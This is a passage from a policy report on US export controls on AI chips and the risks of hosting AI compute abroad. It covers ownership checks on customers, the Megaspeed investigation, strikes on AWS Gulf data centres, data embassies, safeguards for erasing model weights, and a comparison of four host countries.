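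The Act would not necessarily require pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections and company attestations as alternatives. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knew the date could move chips around before the inspectors came. The objection is sound, though the Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

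The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this or put it in writing. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software suggest that basic checks are feasible, but neither shows that the checks can withstand a well-funded smuggler.

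Congress had not passed the Act by 5 December 2026. Negotiators are considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A developer ordering chips for 2028 should probably ask the manufacturer now whether the chips will support location checks.

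### Finding the customer's ultimate parent

To find out who controls a customer, an operator starts with the company register where the customer is incorporated. It looks up the shareholders, then the shareholders of each company among them, until it reaches the top of the chain. It also has to find out where the top company is headquartered, which may differ from where it is registered. For example, a Singapore customer could belong to a Cayman Islands company whose managers all work in Shenzhen.

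Some registers don't publish shareholders, so the operator has to ask the customer for documents. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists 11 "red flags", warning signs that oblige a company to investigate further. One is a refusal to disclose the ultimate parent's location. According to Morgan Lewis, another red flag for a chip supplier is a cloud company that can't confirm that its users have no headquarters in China. BIS also advises suppliers to look more closely at data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers, which would include the 50-megawatt site in the example.

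Shell companies are harder to detect because their paperwork may be in order. The guidance also covers clues outside the company register, such as a residential delivery address, according to Kharon, a risk-data company. An operator can also compare the order with the customer's business. For example, a two-month-old company with no revenue that wants 5,000 chips needs to explain who is paying. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this kind of comparison as low. One likely reason is that a shell company can describe itself as an AI start-up.

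An operator that sells through resellers can require them to name their customers and those customers' parent companies, and to accept audits. Morgan Lewis warns that a signed self-certification can't by itself outweigh other signs of a violation. It cites a $140 million corporate penalty from July 2025, the first settlement based on an exporter's "reason to know". An operator that asks only for a signature may therefore end up saving very little.

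Ownership can also change after the contract starts, so one check at the beginning isn't enough. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Under this rule, the restrictions would apply to a customer owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*. The rule could take effect again after that date, so an operator signing a multi-year contract now should check for such owners before then.

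### Adding up a customer's use

Once the operator knows each customer's parent, it can add up the computing power that each group uses. Suppose three customers with the same Chinese parent rent chips at three linked data centres:

| Site | Chips rented | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90 GB200s | 3.6 million |
| Second, through a reseller | 200 H100s | 3.2 million |
| Third | 100 GB300s | 6.0 million |
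| Total | 390 chips | 12.8 million |

No site comes close to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, but together they exceed it. Separate billing systems at each site would not detect this, and neither would a monthly average, since even a brief excess counts. The operator needs a shared record that updates whenever a customer starts or stops using chips, and a way to refuse any request that would take the group over the limit.

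Most of the necessary data already exists, because the software that assigns chips to customers has to track which account is using which chips, where and for how long. An auditor can check total chip use from the software's logs without seeing the customer's prompts, code or model. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this check, since the operator knows which machines it has assigned even if it can't read their memory.

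Logs can also give the operator a rough idea of what a customer is doing. A large training run tends to keep the same chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's use rises and falls with the time of day. However, the operator would probably need documents from the customer or a closer look at the customer's software to tell whether it is training a language model or an exempt recommender system.

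Avellar and Grunewald call audits of cloud companies' capacity relatively invasive and rate their effectiveness as medium. Even a log that omits content can reveal that a company is preparing a new model. An operator could limit this risk by replacing customers' names with codes in the logs and letting auditors identify only the companies they need to investigate. Each customer's code would have to be the same at every site so that auditors could add up its total use across sites.

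### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how long such cases can take. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted AI chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). That month, US and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive.

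After the inspection, the US government confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS will refuse licence applications involving them by default.

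BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could help answer the smuggling allegation, but it wouldn't show who had used the chips remotely.

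Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). That finding doesn't settle the US case, which concerns the EAR.

A BIS listing affects an operator's customers even if nobody proves that chips were diverted. A listed operator will struggle to replace failed chips. If model weights are subject to the EAR, a US developer would probably also need a licence to send a new version of its model to the operator's machines. A developer choosing a foreign operator should ask about its other customers before signing, and reserve the right to end the contract if BIS lists the operator.

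### How many chips go astray

All totals for smuggled chips are rough because smugglers don't report their sales. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Individual cases suggest that the low end of that range is too low for the period since 2024. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth $2.5 billion, almost as much as all the IT equipment in the 100-megawatt example. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 chips if each held eight.

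An unknown number of chips may also have gone to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries during the confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from FDD, another Washington think tank, criticises these sales but gives no figure.

Overseas rentals are even harder to count, because no chip crosses a border when a contract begins. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. That is more than seven times the number of GB200s that now triggers the licence requirement, but one contract is weak evidence of the total. Licence applications from existing operators, due by February 2027, may give BIS its first good count.

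The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inspect only a small part of this trade. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, an average of about 25 per country, or two a month, across all the products it controls. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of all the checks.

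The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. An auditor paid by the operator has a reason to avoid finding problems, so BIS should choose the auditor and receive the report directly. It could then send its own officers mainly to sites where chips have stopped responding or customer records are inconsistent.

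## Seizure, legal orders and military attack in the host country

A host government can use its own laws to take over a data centre, and another country's armed forces can destroy it. Unlike smuggling and spying, neither depends on going unnoticed. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and six months later Amazon told customers that it could not restore some of their data.

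### What a host government can order

A state has authority over what happens on its territory, including in foreign-owned data centres. Police can search the building with a warrant, and a court can order the operator to hand over records or data. If the operator stops paying its debts, a court may freeze the equipment, including servers that belong to a customer, until ownership is settled. Regulators can inspect the site and withdraw its permits. Many states also let their intelligence services issue secret orders, so a developer may never learn that its operator has received one.

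In an emergency, a government may requisition the site, which means using it temporarily without becoming its owner. It may also nationalise the site. International law generally allows a state to take foreign property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. Some investment treaties let the owner claim that compensation before an international tribunal. The United States has had such a treaty with Bahrain since 2001, but it had none with the UAE when the two governments agreed their 2025 framework. A claim can take years, and the owner can usually expect no more than money, which may be enough for lost servers but does not make copied weights secret again.

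A requisition could also put the operator in breach of US law. The host army's use of the cluster would be a transfer under the EAR. In most countries on BIS's restricted lists, that transfer would need a licence, which nobody could get in time.

The effect of a legal order depends on which company receives it. A local operator that stores only encrypted files can't produce readable weights. But if the developer has a local subsidiary, a court could order the subsidiary to get the key from its parent, and could punish its managers if they fail. The developer should therefore keep everyone who can release keys outside the host country. It should also state in writing that local employees have no power to release keys, so that they can show this to a judge.

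### What the operator's home government can order

States also claim authority over their own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the nationality principle, as opposed to the territorial principle the host relies on. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to give the government access to data wherever it is stored. The US law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control". An American court could therefore order a US cloud company in Malaysia to hand over files on its Malaysian servers. Like a local operator, the company can't decrypt a customer's weights without the key.

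The home government can also forbid a company to serve a particular customer. This may be the more useful power for controlling AI, because an operator's managers can usually cut off a customer from the home country. If the host government orders the operator to keep that customer connected, the operator has to disobey one of the two governments. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or an agreement between the states settles it. They expect that the United States will have to negotiate many such claims with host governments.

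### Who runs data centres outside the United States

In a study published in August 2025, Richardson and colleagues wanted to estimate how much foreign computing power governments could reach through operators. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. They checked the articles and announcements behind the answers by hand, and searched manually where it found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion.

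The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. They used investment as a rough measure of computing power because few projects had published their number of chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
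| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies thus run relatively few of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the sample's value. Another 36 per cent of the value had no identified operator, so the US share could be as high as 84 per cent. Among projects with a known operator, the US share is about 75 per cent of the value.

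The sample may not represent the world's data centres well. A search for "sovereign" projects probably over-represents government-backed sites compared with ordinary commercial ones, which would tend to understate the US share. Planned projects count as much as working ones, although 12 per cent of all the projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

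The researchers' figure of about 53 per cent for the share of the value run by foreign companies is slightly too high, because it adds the American and Chinese shares and most of the Chinese share is in China itself. Adding only Chinese companies' sites abroad to the American share gives about 49 per cent.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity:

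0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 54 per cent is an industry estimate of the share of capacity located in the United States, based on a count of the largest cloud companies' data centres. The 48 per cent is a share of investment in a different set of projects. The researchers call the total a rough approximation.

Even a perfect count would show only where Washington could send an order. An American operator can keep records for US investigators, check its customers and turn off their access. But its nationality does not stop the host's police from entering the building, and its local employees may obey the police before they obey the company. An American operator is therefore a limited safeguard for a developer worried about the host government. The study also suggests that local land and local money may not be enough to make a host government's data centre independent of the United States.

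### Data embassies

A host can also agree in advance not to use its powers. The law firm Reed Smith describes a data embassy as a data centre in one country that is under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first one in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre so that its government could keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg treats the Estonian area much like an embassy, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Monaco set up its own data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021.

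These arrangements protect government data and depend on trust between friendly European states. The essay *Data embassies*, which criticises the idea, calls it "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". Luxembourg's police could still force their way into the data centre. Estonia is relying on the threat of diplomatic damage to deter them. That damage would be serious for Luxembourg, a small country whose economy depends on foreigners' confidence in its laws.

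Gulf states now want to offer similar protection more widely. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, which would let foreign law apply to data hosted in the kingdom. According to CST, the Saudi communications regulator, the draft has three models. A "Private Center" is for foreign countries, while an "Extended Center" and a "Virtual Center" are aimed at major AI and cloud companies. A hub can be an entire data centre or an isolated part of one, according to *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* by the law firm CMS. The draft was still not law according to the version of CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* available in May 2026.

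The UAE company G42 markets "Digital Embassies", together with a system called Greenshield, to governments as a way to run their AI services abroad under their own law. Computer Weekly reports that the legal protection comes from agreements between governments.

A private US developer could not sign such an agreement. The US government would have to negotiate one that expressly covered commercial property, including model weights, and nothing in the UAE's public offer suggests that this is available. The Saudi draft is more promising because two of its models are for companies. Before relying on it, a developer would want the final law to define "data" to include weights in a server's memory as well as files on a disk. The host would also have to give up secret intelligence orders as well as ordinary warrants. Because the developer would need the protection most in an emergency, it would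 also need to know whether the Saudi government could suspend the protection then.

Even a good data embassy law would not free the developer from US export controls. If anything, it would strengthen the US government's position, because the host would have accepted that American law applies inside the data embassy. The law also would not bind a third country. Bahrain passed its data embassy law eight years before the war, yet has suffered some of the worst damage to data centres.

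### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and network connections, all within about 100 kilometres of one another. A customer that keeps copies in two or three zones should stay online if one burns down or loses power.

On 1 March 2026, drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). AWS described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from putting out fires. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* lists the failed UAE zones as mec1-az2 and mec1-az3, and about 60 affected services. The failed zone in Bahrain was mes1-az2.

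The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites simultaneously. Engineers plan for zones to fail independently, as they would in a fire or a power cut, but an enemy that wants a region offline will attack several zones at once.

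Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. Careem moved overnight to AWS regions elsewhere, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Other customers waited much longer. Tom's Hardware reported that AWS later warned that repairs would take months, suspended the relevant billing and urged customers to restore their systems from remote backups.

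The ceasefire between the United States and Iran collapsed in July. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). In March AWS had reported trouble in one Bahrain zone, but by September it described damage across several, more than its multi-zone services could withstand (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*). These statements are consistent with a serious second attack, but they don't establish how much damage the missiles did.

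On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in mec1-az2 or only in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions. It was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

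An AI developer that only served its model from one of these sites would not have lost the weights, because the original would be in its home country. A strike is also a poor way to steal a model, since servers soon lose the contents of their memory when the power goes out. The developer would have lost the chips and the customers who depended on them.

### Who pays for the damage

*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) warns that standard property and business-interruption policies often exclude acts of war. The owner of a bombed data centre may therefore receive no compensation. If the exclusion is broad, the insurer may also refuse to pay for indirect damage, such as servers ruined by sprinklers after a drone starts a fire. Specialist war policies exist, but they are complex, and insurers often dispute claims under them. Owners would benefit from checking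 how quickly the insurer can cancel, because a policy that ends a week after fighting starts gives little protection to a building that can't be moved.

An uninsured owner risks a large loss for a small saving. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example cost $4.4 billion and saved $65 million a year. A 1.5 per cent yearly chance of losing the whole site would cancel that saving on average, even before counting lost sales. The break-even chance would be somewhat higher for an older site, because its chips are worth less.

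Suing the attacker is unlikely to help. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US navy cut during the Spanish-American War. The cables belonged to a British company whose concession required it to carry official Spanish messages. The tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company no compensation for a legitimate act of war. A cloud company with government and military customers would face the same argument.

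The owner may also have to refund its customers. Service contracts usually excuse a provider for failures caused by events beyond its control (force majeure). But in 2017 Dubai's courts rejected this defence from an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The company had signed the contract after the war began, so the courts considered such disruption foreseeable. Abuwasel, a lawyer who practises before the UAE's courts, expects judges to treat strikes on data centres similarly unless the contract explicitly puts the risk on the customer. The foreseeability argument seems much stronger for contracts signed since March 2026 than for those signed in peacetime, when few people expected attacks on data centres.

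### Whether military customers made the sites a target

The IRGC justified the March attacks by saying the data centres supported US military and intelligence networks. Iranian state media said the US military was using AI systems hosted on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

Under the usual legal test, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but many lawyers consider this test binding on everyone. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, who in this case could not use their banks.

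Under that test, Iran would have to show that these buildings were used for military work, or soon would be, not just that the US military is an AWS customer somewhere. It published no such evidence. It even said that it had struck Bahrain to find out what part such centres played in supporting the enemy, which suggests that it did not know. Abuwasel goes too far in concluding that private technology used partly by armed forces "inevitably becomes a legitimate target". Such technology may well be targeted, but whether the attack is legitimate depends on how the particular building is used.

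A developer could refuse military work at its foreign site and ask the operator about other tenants. This would improve its legal position and might persuade a careful enemy to attack other targets instead. It would not have helped much against Iran, which in April threatened US technology companies in the region, including Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. That month, Iran's armed forces also released a video with a map purporting to show the location of Stargate UAE. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

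Laws that require companies to keep government data in the country make the problem worse by putting data from banks, ministries and defence contractors in the same few buildings. They can also force customers to keep their backups nearby, and may prohibit emergency transfers abroad. Model weights seldom fall under such rules, but if a developer moves to another country, the rules may prevent its Emirati customers from following.

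### Distant copies, concrete and air defence

The cheapest protection is to keep a copy of the software and data in another part of the world. A developer that serves a model abroad already has a copy at home, but finding somewhere to run it is harder. Keeping another 50 megawatts of chips idle in case of war would cost nearly $500 million a year at the rates used earlier. A more realistic plan is to reserve less capacity elsewhere, move the most important customers there, and give the rest slower service or a smaller model.

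Distant backups are harder to keep securely when a model is trained abroad. Training produces new weights on the site, and to resume the run elsewhere the developer needs both those weights and the optimiser state, the record that guides the next adjustments. Together these might take up 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could send them in about three hours. If the site limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second to prevent theft, the same backup would take more than five months. The developer would have to open a fast, closely guarded route for backups or risk losing the run.

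The UAE is trying to make its data centres harder to destroy. Four people told Reuters that its 5-gigawatt campus, originally planned for one site of about 26 square kilometres, will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The plans also include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was keeping the project's specifics under review.

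Spreading the chips across several sites forces an attacker to use more weapons, but every part of the UAE is within range of Iranian missiles. Each extra site also needs its own guards. If five sites each needed the 100 security and compliance staff assumed earlier, those staff would cost $75 million a year instead of $15 million. Burying the servers protects the most expensive equipment, but they still need power and cooling from the surface, so an attacker can hit the substation or the cooling plant instead. Those are easier to replace than 30,000 chips, so burial can limit the damage to an outage of weeks or months rather than a total loss.

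Air defence depends on the host and its allies because a private company can pay for concrete protection but can't normally operate its own missile batteries. In a long war, the armed forces will decide whether to use scarce interceptors to protect a data centre or an air base. Moving military data into separate mountain sites might also help commercial tenants by weakening the argument that their buildings are military targets.

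### Erasing weights and disabling chips

None of those measures would stop an army or the host country's police from taking a working server, so the developer needs a way to remove the weights before anyone can copy them.

The copies of the weights in memory need to be erased, but the encrypted files on disk can be left as they are. An H200 can overwrite its own memory in well under a second. Cutting the power also clears memory, usually within seconds or minutes, but a skilled attacker can make ordinary memory modules hold their data longer by chilling them. It is therefore safer to overwrite the weights before cutting the power.

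The servers should need regular permission to keep running, because anyone planning to seize the site would cut its network cables first. That would block an erase command sent from the developer's home country. For example, each server could request a signed approval every hour and erase its weights if none arrived for six hours, so cutting the cables would itself lead to erasure.

Under that design, an ordinary network failure would also shut the site down. A broken cable that took a day to repair would cost the 50-megawatt site more than $1 million, and three cables in the Red Sea broke in 2024. A backup satellite link would reduce the risk, since the approvals are small enough to send that way. The developer could shorten the grace period when tensions rise, which would give an intruder less time but cause more false alarms. A door sensor or broken rack seal could trigger erasure immediately,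 but only in the affected rack, so that a technician's mistake does not stop the whole site.

Local employees should not be able to prevent the erasure, because someone could threaten them into stopping it. It is also better if they don't have to start it, because deleting data after a court has ordered its preservation may be a crime, and the police can arrest the people on site. An automatic system that the developer disclosed beforehand in its contracts gives them a better defence, though a hostile prosecutor may not accept it. Erasing a server's memory comes too late if an intruder secretly opened the server weeks earlier.

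Disabling the chips is a separate decision with much higher stakes than erasing the weights. The developer can replace erased weights at almost no cost by sending another copy, but the example site's chips, servers and network cost about $1.5 billion, so destroying them after a false alarm would be a disaster. A reversible lock that stops a chip from working until it receives a new code from outside the country would be better.

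The US government may want such a lock more than the developer does, because a seized cluster without weights is still a powerful computer, and its new owner could run an open-weight model on it the same day. But the lock would have to be built into the chip, since a government that controls the building can reinstall the rest of the software. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips did not have kill switches and should not have them. Many foreign buyers, who fear being cut off in a trade dispute, would agree. Until chips include such locks, an operator's main options are to remove essential parts, destroy the machines by hand or accept that an occupier will get them.

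### Whether the danger rules out the Gulf

Some companies have already pulled back. Pure Data Centre Group, a data centre developer, paused its planned investments in the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, had not signed a lease well over a year after the announcement. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

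The opposing view is that the region will recover its appeal once the fighting stops. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports a forum's prediction that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment. Some evidence supports this view. Work on the first phase of the campus has continued, AWS is replacing its damaged equipment, and customers with distant copies recovered quickly. Amazon's shares also rose about 3 per cent after the March attack. But Abuwasel notes that analysts expected customers to buy more backup capacity in other regions, so the rise is poor evidence that investors considered the Gulf safe.

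However, within seven weeks of the June forum, the ceasefire had ended and Iran was claiming to have destroyed the Bahrain site. By September the UAE was redesigning the campus, so its plans were affected after all. Companies that have already spent billions in the region, and the newspapers of countries that want them to stay, have good reason to sound calm about the risks.

The case for caution is stronger for a new site meant to save money, because the saving is too small to justify even a modest chance of losing the chips. A developer that mainly wants to serve Gulf customers can justify more risk, provided it can move those customers to another site. It should probably rent capacity for short periods instead of buying chips, and have a clear right to stop paying if the site goes offline. The owner would then bear most of the war risk and presumably charge for it, but the developer would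 avoid a sudden $2 billion loss.

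## Norway, Malaysia, India and the UAE compared

A US company could fill a 100-megawatt data centre in any of these four countries without a chip licence, although in the UAE it would have to be on BIS's list of approved companies. A local company needs no destination licence in Norway or India but needs one in Malaysia. In the UAE only G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt, and only until April 2027.

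According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, about 100,000 GB200s at the site in Abilene, Texas, draw just over 200 megawatts. A 100-megawatt project would therefore hold about 50,000. The table assumes that the site's operator owns the chips and that Chinese companies use fewer than 301 of them.

| | Norway | Malaysia | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cheap in the north, but taxes may rise | About 11 US cents per kWh on average | Roughly 8 to 10 US cents, depending on the state | Similar total site cost to the US |
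| Time to power | No new grid reservations until August 2027 | About 12 months on the utility's fast track | Slower than the US on average | About 22 months before the war |
| Tax on profits | 22% | 24%, with incentives for some projects | Holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies | Not decisive in the earlier comparison |
| Large projects | Narvik, Fyresdal | Google, $15 billion | Google in Visakhapatnam, $15 billion | Stargate UAE |
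| Export group | A:5 | No A or D group, but one of the five listed countries | A:5 | A:5, with a list of approved companies |
| Licence for a US operator | No | No, if the exporter reports monthly | No | No, if listed |
| Licence for a local operator | No | Yes | No | Yes, except G42 and Core42 for now |

### Norway: few legal obstacles, little spare power

Northern Norway has long had some of Europe's cheapest wholesale electricity. Paying 4 cents per kilowatt-hour there would save the project about $31 million a year compared with the US price used earlier. The cool climate would also reduce cooling costs. Norwegian wages are high, though, so the building would probably not be cheaper.

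Getting a grid connection is the main difficulty in Norway. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* that the government has concluded there is too little power for everyone in the queue. It may follow Denmark in defining by law which data centres are useful to society. According to figures from Statnett, the national grid company, cited in Klassekampen's *Over halvparten av Norges kraftoverskudd kan gå til datasentre innen 2027* (2026), new data centres could take 60 per cent of Norway's power surplus by the end of 2027.

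On 3 December five Norwegian parties agreed on stricter data centre rules. Teige (2026), in *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*, reports that a pause on new grid reservations runs until August 2027, though sites that already have technical approval can still connect. The parties want grid companies to remove unrealistic projects from the queue regularly. They also want the government to study a permit scheme and a fee for large unused reservations, which developers would lose if they dropped their projects. Parliament is due to consider the agreement on 11 December.

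A US company starting from scratch would therefore wait at least eight months just to reserve power. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a delay of that length costs between $353 million and $543 million over the life of a US site. That is more than the company would save from twelve years of the cheaper electricity. The company would do better to rent space at a site that already has approval. Nscale and Aker announced a 230-megawatt project near Narvik in 2025, and EdgeConneX is building a data centre in Fyresdal that Klassekampen says could become the largest in northern Europe. If the rules clear speculative projects from the queue, those that remain may connect sooner.

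A higher electricity tax could also reduce Norway's advantage. In budget talks in November, the Labour government agreed to study raising the tax for data centres (Digi.no, *Vil utrede høyere elavgift for datasentre*, 2026). The Christian Democrats want to more than quadruple the tax, to the Swedish and Finnish level (Tálos, *KrF vil øke strømavgiften for datasentre til svensk og finsk nivå*, 2026). An increase of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the project $21 million a year, two-thirds of the assumed saving.

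### India: a tax holiday against slow construction

India's 2026 budget gave foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from cloud services sold to customers worldwide from Indian data centres. The companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday is worth more than half a billion dollars for an eligible site, which comes to about $60 million a year over twelve years. That is nearly three times the saving from electricity that is 3 cents cheaper. The holiday would be worth less to a company that had to pay much of the tax it saved in India to the US instead.

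Hosting in India is unlikely to save much on electricity. Many states there charge industry more to keep prices down for farmers and households, and tariffs of 7 to 9 rupees per kilowatt-hour, close to the US price, are common.

India ranked fifth of the ten countries in the model and would rise to second if it built data centres a year faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai that the US company Colt began operating six years after buying the land. One slow project may not be typical, and the six years include early planning that the model's other timelines leave out. Still, a one-year delay would cost about as much as the tax holiday saves, so a company should get a written connection date before relying on the holiday.

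The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put India in Country Group A:5 in 2018, and its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places India in none of the D groups. Of the four countries, however, only Norway was among the AI Diffusion Rule's favoured destinations, which BIS lists in *Part 740*. If BIS had enforced that rule, an Indian operator would have faced limits that a Norwegian one would not have. Now that the rule has been rescinded, both can buy advanced chips without a destination licence.

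### Malaysia: a boom that depended partly on Chinese customers

Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that they made up 35.2 per cent of all approved investment. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, though Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects. Much of that capacity must still be planned rather than built, since it exceeds the usual peak demand of the whole Malay Peninsula.

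Cheap electricity doesn't explain Malaysia's data-centre boom. The energy regulator set an average base tariff for the peninsula of 45.4 sen (about 11.3 US cents) per kilowatt-hour from July 2025. Large users' rates vary with voltage and time of use, but at the average rate the project would pay $21 million a year more than in the United States. Fast grid connections may be a better explanation. In 2023 Tenaga Nasional, the main utility, introduced a fast track that it said could connect a data centre in about 12 months, although it said this before applications reached their present level.

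In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a strategic trade permit. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before an export if they know or reasonably suspect that it will involve misuse. The ministry introduced the permit to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods.

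The permit covers chips leaving the country, so it would help customs officers stop a shipment to China. It doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor, the southern state where many of the data centres are. BIS closed that gap in November.

### How Malaysia responded to the November rule

The government chose to comply, and on 18 November Johari said operators should follow the new US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centres that serve third parties. After BIS moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies, operators were told, on the ministry's instructions, not to host the companies, lease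 them space or provide them services.

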